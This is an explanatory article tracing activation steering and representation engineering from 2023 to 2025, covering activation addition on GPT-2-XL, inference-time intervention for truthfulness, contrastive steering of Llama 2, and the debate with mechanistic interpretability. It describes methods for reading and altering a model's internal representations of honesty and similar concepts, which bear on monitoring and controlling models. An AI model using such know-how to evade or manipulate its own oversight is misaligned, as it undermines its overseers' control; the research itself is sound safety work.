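# The rise of activation steering and representation engineering, 2023–2025, and the evidence that tempered it

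## How a language model is read and steered through its activations

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. In the most common form, a researcher runs the model on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that show the opposite, then subtracts the second set of activations from the first. The researcher adds the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it answers a new question. Adding a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) should make the answers more flattering, and subtracting it should make them blunter. Representation engineering is the broader effort to find how a model encodes concepts such as honesty and to use that knowledge to monitor or control the model. Both drew wide attention in 2023, and much of the work since has tested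 how far the early claims hold.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Almost every language model in wide use is a transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer gets from input to prediction. The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a small neural network called an MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. A last step converts the final vector into next-token probabilities.

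The numbers in these vectors are activations. The model computes them anew for each text, while its weights are set during training and stay the same for every text. "An activation" usually means the whole list of numbers for one token at one layer, which has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer computes a result from the vector it receives and adds it to that vector, so if x goes in and the layer computes F, x + F comes out. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the previous layers have added. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

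Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream is the same operation that every layer performs. Later layers receive only the sum, so they process the added vector just as they would another layer's output. Because those layers contain nonlinear steps, the vector changes every later computation in ways that nobody can predict from the vector alone.

### Concepts as directions

Reading and steering a model through its activations depends on the structure described by the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space, where each activation is a point. In the formulation of *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the strength of a concept corresponds to how far the activation lies along the concept's direction. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023)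 explicitly extends the hypothesis to steering, stating that, given the right vector for a concept, one can move any residual stream activation towards that concept by adding the vector.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three claims that "linear" can cover: that a simple classifier can read the concept off the activations, that moving activations along a direction changes the output, and that activations are sums of such directions. The first claim does not imply the second, just as a fuel gauge tracks the petrol in the tank but pushing the needle up adds no petrol. Steering works only if later layers use the direction to compute the output and the direction has the same meaning on new texts as on the texts it came from.

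### Finding, reading and adding a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. Take n texts that show the behaviour and n that show its opposite, record one activation from each, and subtract the averages:

v = (1/n) Σ a⁺ − (1/n) Σ a⁻

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations on the two kinds of text. When the texts come in matched pairs, as Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, note, this equals the average of the differences within pairs. Such a pair is a contrast pair. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used very close ones: the same multiple-choice question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. Whatever the two texts share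 should drop out in the subtraction.

Reading a concept without changing the activation h means projecting h onto the concept's direction v. One multiplies the matching entries of h and v and adds up the products, which gives h·v. If one first divides v by its length to make it a unit vector, the result is the distance of h along that direction.

Steering is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

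Suppose a toy model's activations each have three numbers. Two texts with the behaviour give (2,1,0) and (4,1,2), and two texts without it give (0,1,1) and (2,1,1). The averages are (3,1,1) and (1,1,1), so their difference is v = (2,0,0). The second number cancels because it is the same in all four texts. The third is noise, which cancels only when both pairs are used, since the first pair alone gives (2,0,−1) and the second gives (2,0,1).

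A new text produces h = (1,3,2). Its reading along the unit vector (1,0,0) is 1, the average for texts without the behaviour. Steering with α = 1.5 adds (3,0,0), which gives h′ = (4,3,2) and a reading of 4. In general, the reading rises by α times the length of v. A strength of 1 would have raised the reading to 3, the average for texts with the behaviour, so 1.5 overshoots. No threshold on the reading can separate the two groups perfectly, because one text from each group has a reading of 2.

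A related operation removes the concept's component from h by subtracting h's projection onto the direction. In the example, this leaves (0,3,2). *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula.

### When directions overlap

Steering works cleanly in the toy example partly because v changes only one of the three numbers. For any other concept, with unit direction u, steering changes the reading by α(v·u), which is zero only if v and u are perpendicular. The reading along (0,1,0) stays at 3, but the reading along (0.6, 0.8, 0) rises from 3 to 4.8, which is an unintended change.

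One reason to expect such overlaps is the superposition hypothesis, which Bartoszcze and colleagues discuss alongside the linear one. It holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some features' directions would have to overlap. The data can add further overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction taken from a finite set of contrast texts may also pick up factors that happen to occur alongside the target. Suppose the texts with the behaviour were also longer, and length raised their second number from 1 to 2. Then v becomes (2,1,0), and every attempt to steer the behaviour with it also steers length.

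Whether two concepts are perpendicular depends on the coordinates used. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes, so rotating it, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Rotation preserves angles, but if one sets aside the normalisation step before each layer, matching changes to the weights can also absorb a stretch, which does not preserve them. The formal version of the linear representation hypothesis by Park and colleagues (2024), which *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* summarises, therefore posits a "causal inner product" under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. The ordinary dot product, h·v, does not guarantee this. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in the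 representations they treat as equivalent.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong one, that all or the vast majority are. Bartoszcze and colleagues find far more support for the weak version, and researchers have found exceptions to the strong one, such as the days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that approximate linearity is enough for steering, as long as adding a vector has predictable effects at some places in the model. That seems right, but the weak version does not identify in advance which behaviours are represented linearly enough to steer, so each one has to be tested.

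### The choices behind every steering vector

The formulas leave a good deal open, and two groups that both report "steering for honesty" may have done quite different things.

The first step is to choose the layer at which to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two versions of Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, and compared the effects on held-out questions. Steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter version, and at layers 14 and 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. When they plotted the activations, texts with and without a behaviour began to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, the separation appeared abruptly between layers 9 and 10. Other methods add vectors at many layers at once.

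Token position matters both for collecting activations and for adding the vector. Panickssery and colleagues collected activations at the answer letter and added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Wehner and colleagues report that others collect activations at the last token or average them over the whole text, and that some add the vector only at the last token of the query, hoping its effect will carry through the answer. Adding it at every generated token can steer the model more strongly but do more damage to its other abilities.

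Steering strength has no standard unit. In the toy example v has length 2, so α = 1.5 shifts the activation by 3. A researcher who first scaled v to length 1 would write α = 3 for the same intervention. Whether a shift is large also depends on the size of the activations at that layer. Steering too strongly makes the text worse. Panickssery and colleagues limited their range of multipliers after both GPT-4 and human readers judged that larger ones reduced the quality of the writing. Some methods rescale the activation after the addition to keep its overall size normal.

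The contrast data determines what the vector represents. Researchers take texts from existing datasets, write them by hand, or generate them with a language model, which can introduce its own biases. Wehner and colleagues prefer matched pairs to two unrelated sets of texts because pairs isolate the concept better. If the answer that shows the behaviour is always option A, the subtraction yields a direction that mixes the behaviour with the letter A, so researchers shuffle the order of the options.

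### Steering beside the older methods

People used fine-tuning and prompting to change a model's behaviour long before steering. In Ostermann and colleagues' analogy, fine-tuning reshapes a landscape, prompting changes the starting point of a path through it, and steering deflects the path.

| Method | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input: an instruction in ordinary language | No training, but results vary with the wording and the instruction takes up context |
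| Few-shot examples | The input: several worked examples before the request | No training, but more tokens on every request and sensitivity to the order of the examples |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, through further training | Data, computing time, a separate copy of the model, and a risk of losing earlier abilities |
| LoRA | Small low-rank additions to the weights, while the original weights stay frozen | Far less computing and storage, but still a training run |
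| Activation steering | The activations, while the model runs | Contrast data, a search for layer and strength, and access to the model's internals |

A steering vector is much smaller than a weight update. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, one square weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 LoRA update represents the change to that matrix with two thin matrices, which hold about 65,000 numbers in total. A steering vector for one layer holds 4,096 numbers.

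The difference in computing time is smaller. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune the smaller Llama 2 chat model on 1,000 examples. Generating a steering vector took under five minutes on one processor, not counting the search over layers and strengths. Steering needs only forward runs of the model, whereas fine-tuning also requires computing how each weight should change. Access to the model limits steering more than computing time does. Anyone can write a prompt for a commercial model, but a customer who sees only its text output cannot add anything to its residual stream.

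### What advocates hoped for

Wehner and colleagues list the advantages that made the approach attractive. One was that it might need only a few examples, since the model already encodes the concept and the researcher only has to locate it. Researchers have used anywhere from a single pair of prompts to the hundreds of pairs that Panickssery and colleagues used for each vector, which is still little data compared with fine-tuning.

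Another attraction of steering was that it leaves the model's weights unchanged. An operator can add a vector for one request and remove it for the next, which restores the original model. Full fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can't be switched off this way. The two methods are more similar than they look, however, because adding a vector to the output of an MLP is mathematically the same as changing the MLP's output bias. Steering can also still harm the model's other abilities while the vector is on.

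Advocates also wanted finer control than prompts allow. A prompt can ask for "slightly more formal" answers, but the steering strength, α, can take any value. *Belief Dynamics* reports that effects are roughly linear for strengths between −1 and 1 and taper off beyond that. It models each unit of strength as adding a constant amount to the behaviour's log-odds. If that amount is 1, the behaviour's probability rises from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, gaining less with each unit.

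The most ambitious hope was that steering could control a model where instructions fail. A model may misread or disregard an instruction, but a steering vector changes its computation whatever the prompt contains. Panickssery and colleagues suggested that steering might also isolate a behaviour more cleanly than a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation), because the vector averages over many examples instead of depending on one choice of words. To support that claim, a vector has to outperform a well-written prompt on the same task without doing more damage elsewhere. Wehner and colleagues warn that most of the comparisons they found came from papers on representation engineering itself.

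## Early vector experiments and the first steered language models, to August 2023

Researchers were subtracting one vector from another to isolate a concept before large language models existed. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained small networks to predict words from their context, which gave each word a vector. Differences between these vectors carried meaning, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to that of "queen". But a word had the same vector in every sentence, and the arithmetic only solved analogy puzzles and did not change what a running model wrote.

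In 2016, Tom White applied a similar method to images. An image generator turns a vector into an image, so White took the average vector of smiling faces and subtracted the average vector of faces that were not smiling, in effect using the difference in means. Adding more of this "smile vector" turned a neutral face into a broad grin. White also ran into the method's main weakness, because women in his photo collection smiled more often than men, and the vector therefore made faces less masculine too until he balanced the two groups. His work left open whether the method would work on a language model, which produces text over many steps.

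The first attempts on language models found their vectors by optimisation. In 2020 Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier to push a model's activations towards a chosen attribute, such as positive sentiment, while it wrote. Nishant Subramani and colleagues coined the term "steering vector" in 2022. They froze a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, picked a sentence and adjusted a random vector until adding it to the activations made the model output that sentence almost word for word. They could also change a text's sentiment by arithmetic on these vectors. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues point out in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023) that each new vector needed its own run of gradient descent, the step-by-step search also used to train networks. A vector found this way is also weaker evidence about how the model represents things, because the search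 may exploit whatever happens to work. If subtracting one activation from another yields a usable vector, the model must already have some linear structure.

Alex Turner and several colleagues had tried plain subtraction on a much simpler system, a network with 3.7 million parameters that moved a mouse through pictures of mazes towards a piece of cheese (Mini et al., *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). The team recorded the network's activations on one maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" during a run, the mouse moved as if there were no cheese. Adding another vector, computed from a maze with and without a path to the top-right corner, drew the mouse to that corner. Both vectors also worked in other mazes and in combination.

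Each vector worked in only one direction, and adding the cheese vector or subtracting the corner vector did little. Still, the experiment used the main elements of later work. It changed the mouse's apparent goal without retraining, using a vector computed by subtraction from a single pair of inputs. It did not involve a language model, whose text can go wrong at every word when steered, while a mouse in a maze has only a few possible moves.

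### One prompt pair, added to GPT-2-XL

In May 2023 Turner and four colleagues published a long forum post applying the method to GPT-2-XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI had released in 2019. They called the method activation addition, later shortened to ActAdd. GPT-2-XL has 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers. It was already weak by the standards of the day, since GPT-4 had come out two months earlier.

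Their best-known example starts from the words "Love" and "Hate" and goes as follows.

1. Pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens. GPT-2 treats "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" gets an extra space.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record its activations just before layer 6, at every token position.
3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position.
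4. Multiply the differences by a steering strength of 5.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt, "I hate you because", and add the results just before layer 6, lined up with the start of the prompt. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The steering vector here is really a short sequence of vectors, one for each position:

| Position | Token in the user's prompt | What the researcher adds before layer 6 |
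|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | nothing, because the two activations cancel |
| 1 | I | 5 × ("Love" − "H") |
| 2 | hate | 5 × (space − "ate") |
| 3 | you | nothing |
| 4 | because | nothing |

Position 0 cancels because GPT-2 puts the same marker at the start of every text, and a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing is added directly at the words "you" and "because", but attention in layer 6 and later layers carries the change from the first two words to them and to everything the model writes afterwards. Unlike activation addition, the contrastive method of Panickssery and colleagues adds one averaged vector at every position after the user's prompt.

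GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when the vector was added. The team disclosed that it chose that pair of completions from 30, partly to avoid profanity. For most other examples, it showed the best of three.

Other vectors could change the topic or the facts the model appeared to rely on. A vector made by subtracting a run of spaces from "Bush did 9/11 because" led the model to write that Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the team subtracted "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In the three steered completions they printed, people went to see the tower in the Vatican, Florence and the French Quarter of New Orleans. All three completions put the tower outside Paris, but only one put it near Rome.

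### Measuring weddings

Striking completions are easy to select, so the researchers also measured a vector's effect on text they had not chosen for the purpose. They tested a wedding vector, computed by subtracting the activations for a space from those for " weddings". They scored it by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text (the exponential of the average surprise per token, so lower is better). If the vector works without doing damage, it should lower the perplexity of sentences about weddings and leave that of other sentences unchanged.

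In the first version of the test, GPT-4 wrote one essay on the wedding industry and another on shipping. GPT-2-XL then predicted each essay sentence by sentence, with and without the vector. At a strength of 1, adding the vector at any layer from 10 to 17 lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences without raising it on the shipping sentences. Adding it before layer 9 made the shipping sentences noticeably harder to predict. The perplexity curves for a vegan banana bread recipe and a description of Macedonia had the same shape as those for the shipping essay.

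The vector's effect on a single prediction was equally narrow. After "I'm excited because I'm going to a", it sharply raised the probability of "wedding" but barely changed the probabilities of neutral words such as "party". "Wedding" contributed over 30 times as much to the total change in the model's next-token distribution as the second-largest contributor, "br", the beginning of "bridal".

Turner and colleagues later repeated the perplexity test on sentences from a sample of 300,000 web documents, half of them containing wedding words. They also tested factual recall with ConceptNet, a set of nearly 30,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences, and found that the vector caused almost no change. Another test counted how often the steered model wrote about weddings. Steering was most effective at layer 6, where over 90% of completions contained a wedding word, compared with about 2% without steering.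 However, layer 6 is also among the early layers where steering had worsened results on the shipping sentences.

The perplexity results came from steering at low strength. At layer 16, raising the wedding vector's strength above 3 began to worsen the model's predictions in general, yet the team's demonstrations used strengths of up to 15. The team acknowledged that some of these had probably damaged the model. The perplexity results therefore show that weak steering towards one topic can have almost no side effects, but they do not establish this for the more dramatic demonstrations.

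A further test used a vector for "worst" on restaurant reviews. As intended, negative reviews became more predictable relative to neutral ones, and neutral ones relative to positive ones. But from layer 5 onwards the vector made all the reviews more predictable, even positive ones, so its effect was less specific than the wedding vector's. This is a slight reason for caution in generalising from the wedding result, since weddings have a small and distinctive vocabulary.

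### Was it only a hidden prompt?

Activation addition takes its vector from a prompt, so it might just have the same effect as adding an extra word to the user's text. The team tested this in two ways.

The first test was to check which layers produced the effect. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, recorded before layer 20 and added there at strength 10, made completions abusive. Subtracting the raw word vectors at the model's input and adding the result at layer 20 produced little or no anger. Activations recorded before layer 2 worked some of the time, even though they were much smaller. Scaling them up helped, but they were still less effective than those recorded before layer 20. So the effect depended partly on processing in the layers between the input and layer 20.

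Turner and colleagues then compared the wedding vector with putting the word " weddings" in front of each sentence. Each figure below is a perplexity divided by the unmodified model's, so a value below 1 means better prediction.

| Sentences | Wedding vector | The word " weddings" in front |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| About other things | 0.994 | 1.132 |

On wedding sentences, adding the vector and putting the word "weddings" at the front of the text performed almost equally. On other sentences, the extra word raised perplexity by 13%, while the vector left it about the same. This is good evidence that the vector does not simply work as an extra word. It is poor evidence that steering beats prompting, as the team recognised, because anyone who wanted a model to discuss weddings would write an instruction instead of adding a single word.

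The intervention's size makes its success more surprising. At strength 10, the anger vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to, so it outweighed most of what the model had computed from the prompt at those positions. GPT-2-XL rescales its activations before each attention and MLP step, which may be why so large a vector did not ruin the output. The vector's direction also mattered. A random vector as long as the anger vector at strength 1 had no visible effect on the completions, even though it changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did across dozens of prompts. The anger vector's changes were smaller overall but went in a particular direction.

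### What did not work

The team published their failures next to their successes, and these anticipate much of the later literature:

- "Love" on its own did not make the model more loving. The subtraction of "Hate", or at least of a blank, seemed necessary.
- An hour of searching produced no vector that made the model speak French. The phrase "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" led to sentences about a mare named "appelle".
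- A vector built from the instruction to follow the word "goose" with a scream produced gibberish. The team could make the model mention a vector's content, but could not make it follow a conditional rule.
- Small changes of wording could remove an effect. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked at strength 10, while " anger" minus "calm" had little effect. The lower-case vector was not unusually short, so its length could not explain the difference.
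- Adding the wedding vector to the last words of a prompt, instead of the first, produced slightly more wedding words but broken sentences.

The effect of a given strength was also unpredictable. A vector for talking about weddings made the model produce nonsense at strength 100, while the anger vector still gave readable text at 2,000. The team could not explain this, or why, for one prompt, adding only the first 1,120 of the wedding vector's 1,600 numbers produced more wedding talk than adding all of them.

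One possible reason is that each vector came from a single prompt pair, so the effects of incidental wording did not cancel out. The team noted that they had not yet tried averaging vectors to reduce this noise. White's smile vector still needed balancing even though it came from many photographs, whereas "Love" minus "Hate" comes from two words. Using a single pair made the method quick to try, but it also meant that finding a good vector took trial and error. Turner and colleagues report that they found most of their contrast pairs within minutes, but that they iterated over pairs until they worked.

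### How readers took it

The post attracted far more attention than the announcement of the August paper. A later listing on co-author Lisa Thiergart's profile on the discussion site LessWrong shows the post with 98 comments and a score of 439. The announcement has three comments and a score of 105.

One early commenter called the work the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) that they had seen, and said it had lowered their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe by about one percentage point. They soon ranked RLHF (training a model on human ratings of its answers) higher for what it could get systems to do. But they still thought activation editing had opened up more promising directions, because it acts on a model's internal concepts, whereas RLHF rewards outputs and leaves the inside of the model a black box. They did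 not expect that adding a "be nice" vector to a very powerful system would make it safe.

Other researchers objected to the claim of novelty. One argued that the team had adapted well-explored ideas to a use they cared about, and that calling activation addition a new way of interacting with language models could mislead readers who did not know the earlier work. On this view, it matters little whether a method averages activations or takes a step of gradient descent, or whether it changes activations or weights. An obvious rival was task arithmetic, published by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues in December 2022, which fine-tunes a model on a task and then adds or subtracts the resulting change in weights. Critics asked for a direct comparison, for example on reducing toxic output. Defenders replied that activation addition needed only two short prompts and a forward pass on each, while task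 arithmetic needed a fine-tuning run for every task. The arithmetic was not new, but needing so little compute was a real advance. Without a direct comparison, it was unclear how much performance, if any, was lost in exchange.

Some readers immediately ran their own experiments. One took three English sentences from Wikipedia and built hybrids that began in English and ended in French. Adding the differences between the hybrids and the originals, 56 additions at once, made small GPT-2 write something resembling French. Turner then tried the same additions on GPT-2-XL at layer 20, and it switched to French fairly quickly. The French was bad, but so was the French that GPT-2 wrote without steering. The earlier search for a French vector had therefore failed partly because its contrast pair used one phrase instead of many examples.

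Another reader compared completions produced with "Love" alone and with "Love" minus "Hate", without knowing which vector had produced each. "Love" alone was rated more loving 15 times to 12, and the two tied 13 to 13 on coherence. This was one person's small test, and the software may have treated the activations slightly differently, but the result cast doubt on one of the team's main practical recommendations, which they had based on early trials they could no longer cite. The team replied that their evidence had probably come from other prompt pairs.

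### Steering towards the truth

In June 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues published *Inference-Time Intervention*. Their method, developed independently, also altered activations while the model ran, but it had an obviously useful goal, which was to make the model give true answers. They had noticed that a simple classifier could often tell true answers from false ones from the model's activations, even when the model itself gave the false answer. If the model already contained the information, changing its activations might bring that information into the output.

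Their method works on attention heads. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, each producing a small vector. The layer combines these vectors and adds the result to the residual stream. LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in February 2023, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. The procedure has four steps.

1. Feed the model questions paired with true or false answers, and record the output of every head at the last token.
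2. For each head, train a linear probe (a classifier that draws one flat boundary through the activations) to tell the true answers from the false ones. The best head reached about 83% accuracy on held-out answers, where guessing would give 50%.
3. Keep only the heads whose probes did best. For LLaMA-7B, the researchers settled on 48.
4. At every token the model generates, shift the output of each chosen head in the truthful direction.

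The shift is

x′ = x + ασθ

where x is the head's output, θ is a unit vector in the truthful direction and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. The steering strength α therefore counts standard deviations, which lets one number serve for heads whose activations differ in size. The best direction turned out to be the difference in means between true and false answers. The probes' own directions steered less well, even though they separate the two groups well.

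Turner and colleagues write that inference-time intervention differs from their own method, activation addition, mainly in needing at least dozens of labelled examples instead of two prompts, and in applying the same vector at all positions instead of the first few. It also changes only a small share of the attention heads, in the hope of disturbing less of the model.

Li and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The main score combines the two judgements, since a model could otherwise do well by always declining to comment. The scores for LLaMA-7B were:

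| Method | True and informative |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 30.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1% |
| Inference-time intervention | 43.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% |
| Few-shot prompting and intervention together | 51.4% |

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, the score doubled, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract gives only this larger gain. On the base model, a few worked examples in the prompt raised the score more than the intervention did, and adding the intervention to those examples raised it by about two more points. As the intervention's strength increased, the model gave more true answers but fewer useful ones, so the combined score rose and then fell.

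The result was still a large advance on steering a model to talk about weddings. The team used a standard benchmark, TruthfulQA, compared its method with others, and targeted truthfulness, which matters outside the laboratory. However, the steering directions came from questions in the same benchmark, though not the ones used for scoring, and researchers later questioned how well TruthfulQA measures truthfulness.

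### How the claims grew

In the May post, the team wrote that activation addition might one day let people reconfigure a model's priorities by adding a vector, or might allow only "cute but relatively unimportant stylistic modifications". They said they were highly uncertain which would prove true.

*Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, the August 2023 paper on this work, added some systematic tests to the post's examples, still on GPT-2. Its central claim was that a pair of prompts could control broad properties of the output, such as its topic, without any training and with little loss of performance on other text.

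The October 2024 version has a new title and makes broader claims. Turner and colleagues argue that models have abilities no one knows how to bring out, and that steering may reach some that prompting cannot. They imagine a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Nothing in its training data is both eloquent and mathematical, so perhaps no prompt will produce eloquent mathematics, but a vector might activate both abilities at once. This is a good reason to try steering, but they don't test such a combination in any of their experiments. They also suggest that steering could fully counter prompt injection (hidden instructions in a text that hijack a model), but they don't test this either.

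They tested sentiment and toxicity on two newer models from Meta, OPT (6.7 billion parameters, 2022) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion, 2024). Both tasks used the earlier "Love" minus "Hate" vector. For sentiment, the model had to continue a film review in the opposite mood, and a classifier judged whether it had. For toxicity, the model continued prompts that tend to elicit offensive text, and an automated service scored the result. In the abstract, they claim state-of-the-art results on detoxification and on turning negative reviews positive.

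The table gives the main figures. PREADD and FUDGE are earlier methods that adjust next-token probabilities without changing the activations. Disfluency is the perplexity of the output, measured with another language model, so lower is better.

| Method | Toxicity | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Disfluency, negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.134 | 17.5% | 44.5% | 9.4 |
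| OPT, prompting | 0.200 | 30.7% | 36.5% | 50.9 |
| OPT, activation addition | 0.112 | 43.2% | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| OPT, PREADD-S | 0.134 | 63.1% | 62.4% | 67.1 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 53.2% | 55.1% | 22.7 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 0.114 | 13.8% | 41.7% | 6.1 |
| LLaMA-3, activation addition | 0.108 | 26.8% | 66.9% | 15.2 |

Activation addition's lead in turning negative reviews positive depends on the model. It scores 66.9% on LLaMA-3, but the competing methods were not run on that model. On OPT, where they can be compared directly, activation addition scores 56.4% and PREADD-S 62.4%. For turning positive reviews negative, Turner and colleagues write that only one method beats theirs and that it produces much less fluent text. But in their results FUDGE also beats activation addition, with a disfluency of 25.1, close to the 24.2 for activation addition on OPT.

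The detoxification claim is stronger, since steered OPT has a toxicity score 8% below that of the next-best method, another variant of PREADD, which scored 0.122. The ranking omits a method whose creators had reported a score of 0.043. Turner and colleagues could not reproduce that score, which is a fair reason to leave the method out. They also say that the method's disfluency of 54.6 is too high for practical use, but the PREADD variant they kept has a disfluency of 56.6.

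Fluency is hard to compare across the rows because the sampling settings differed. The team took several of the baseline figures from an earlier paper that used sampling from the model's full range of next tokens. In their own runs, they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 30% of the probability. This restriction makes text more predictable with or without a steering vector, so it lowers measured disfluency. It probably explains some of the gap between activation addition and the other methods, including prompting.

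Comparisons with the same unsteered model avoid most of these problems. In those comparisons, steering with one pair of words raised the rate of sentiment change by 12 to 26 percentage points. Toxicity fell by 0.022 on OPT and by only 0.006 on LLaMA-3. Steering sentiment also made the text less fluent, and when LLaMA-3 continued negative reviews positively, its text was less related to the reviews.

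## Representation engineering and contrastive activation addition, October to December 2023

By the autumn of 2023, several groups had changed a language model's output by altering its activations, each using its own name for the method. Other researchers were training probes to detect concepts in activations. In October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) grouped both kinds of work under the name in its title, calling detection "representation reading" and intervention "representation control".

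About half of the 21 authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The paper cited activation addition and inference-time intervention as forerunners. It contributed an argument about how people should study neural networks and a common procedure, which the authors applied to topics including honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and memorised text.

### Top-down and bottom-up

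Most research on the internals of language models at the time was mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network through its neurons and circuits (small groups of connected components that together do one job). Zou and colleagues call this approach bottom-up and compare it to a school of neuroscience that explains cognition by the connections between individual neurons. They side with a rival school, which explains cognition by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. In their top-down approach, researchers start with a concept such as honesty and look for the pattern of activations that goes with it.

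Their main argument is that the important patterns in a complex system are hard to see at a low level of description. One could in principle derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, or work out what a program does from its assembly code, but this is rarely useful. In their view, representation engineering is not merely applied mechanistic interpretability, just as biology is not merely applied chemistry. They add that changing one small mechanism in a complex system tends to have diffuse and unexpected effects elsewhere, which is why safety engineers commonly work from the top down.

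They also point out that finding a circuit in a network takes considerable manual effort, which is hard to dispute. They note that some networks keep working after researchers delete entire layers, and they call this incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. This argument is weaker because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so deleting one leaves the other layers' direct contributions in place. A network with redundant circuits would also survive the deletion.

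A defender of circuit analysis can reply that the top-down method finds only what researchers already thought to look for. To find an honesty direction, a researcher has to write prompts that vary in honesty. The resulting direction correlates with honesty in those prompts, but the method does not explain what computes the direction or when it will stop working.

In 2023 Zou and colleagues recommended research on both representation engineering and mechanistic interpretability, and hoped that the two would eventually converge. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models*, also treat the two as complementary. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) places representation engineering within concept-based interpretability, as the part that manipulates what probes detect.

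Dan Hendrycks, the last-named author of the 2023 paper, later became more critical of mechanistic interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers in May, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue for spending less on mechanistic work and planning as if it will fail. They write that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out the rare cases, which are often where the risks lie. They also cite a study of circuits in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, that took months and only partly explained a single task. The essay opens with a decision Google DeepMind researchers had made two months earlier to lower the priority of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that split activations into many features, few of which are active at once. SAEs had done worse than a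 simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The essay partly answers Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hoped that mechanistic interpretability would deliver an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that MRI is itself top-down, since it shows which brain regions are active during a task but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron.

In *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum thread about the essay, the first contributor asked why the two approaches could not coexist. They cited Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic amplified one SAE feature until its model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. This is activation steering with a vector from the bottom-up tradition, so the two approaches already overlap in practice. Another contributor listed several known faults of SAEs but still wanted a method that would find all of a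 model's features without being told what to look for, and asked for comparisons with strong baselines.

Both sides need baseline comparisons. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge SAEs against a simple baseline but mention none when they list representation engineering's achievements. Their point about compression also counts against representation engineering, because a single honesty vector is an even shorter summary of a model than a circuit diagram.

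### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues used a method they named linear artificial tomography (LAT), after brain scanning, to read concepts such as truthfulness in a model's representations.

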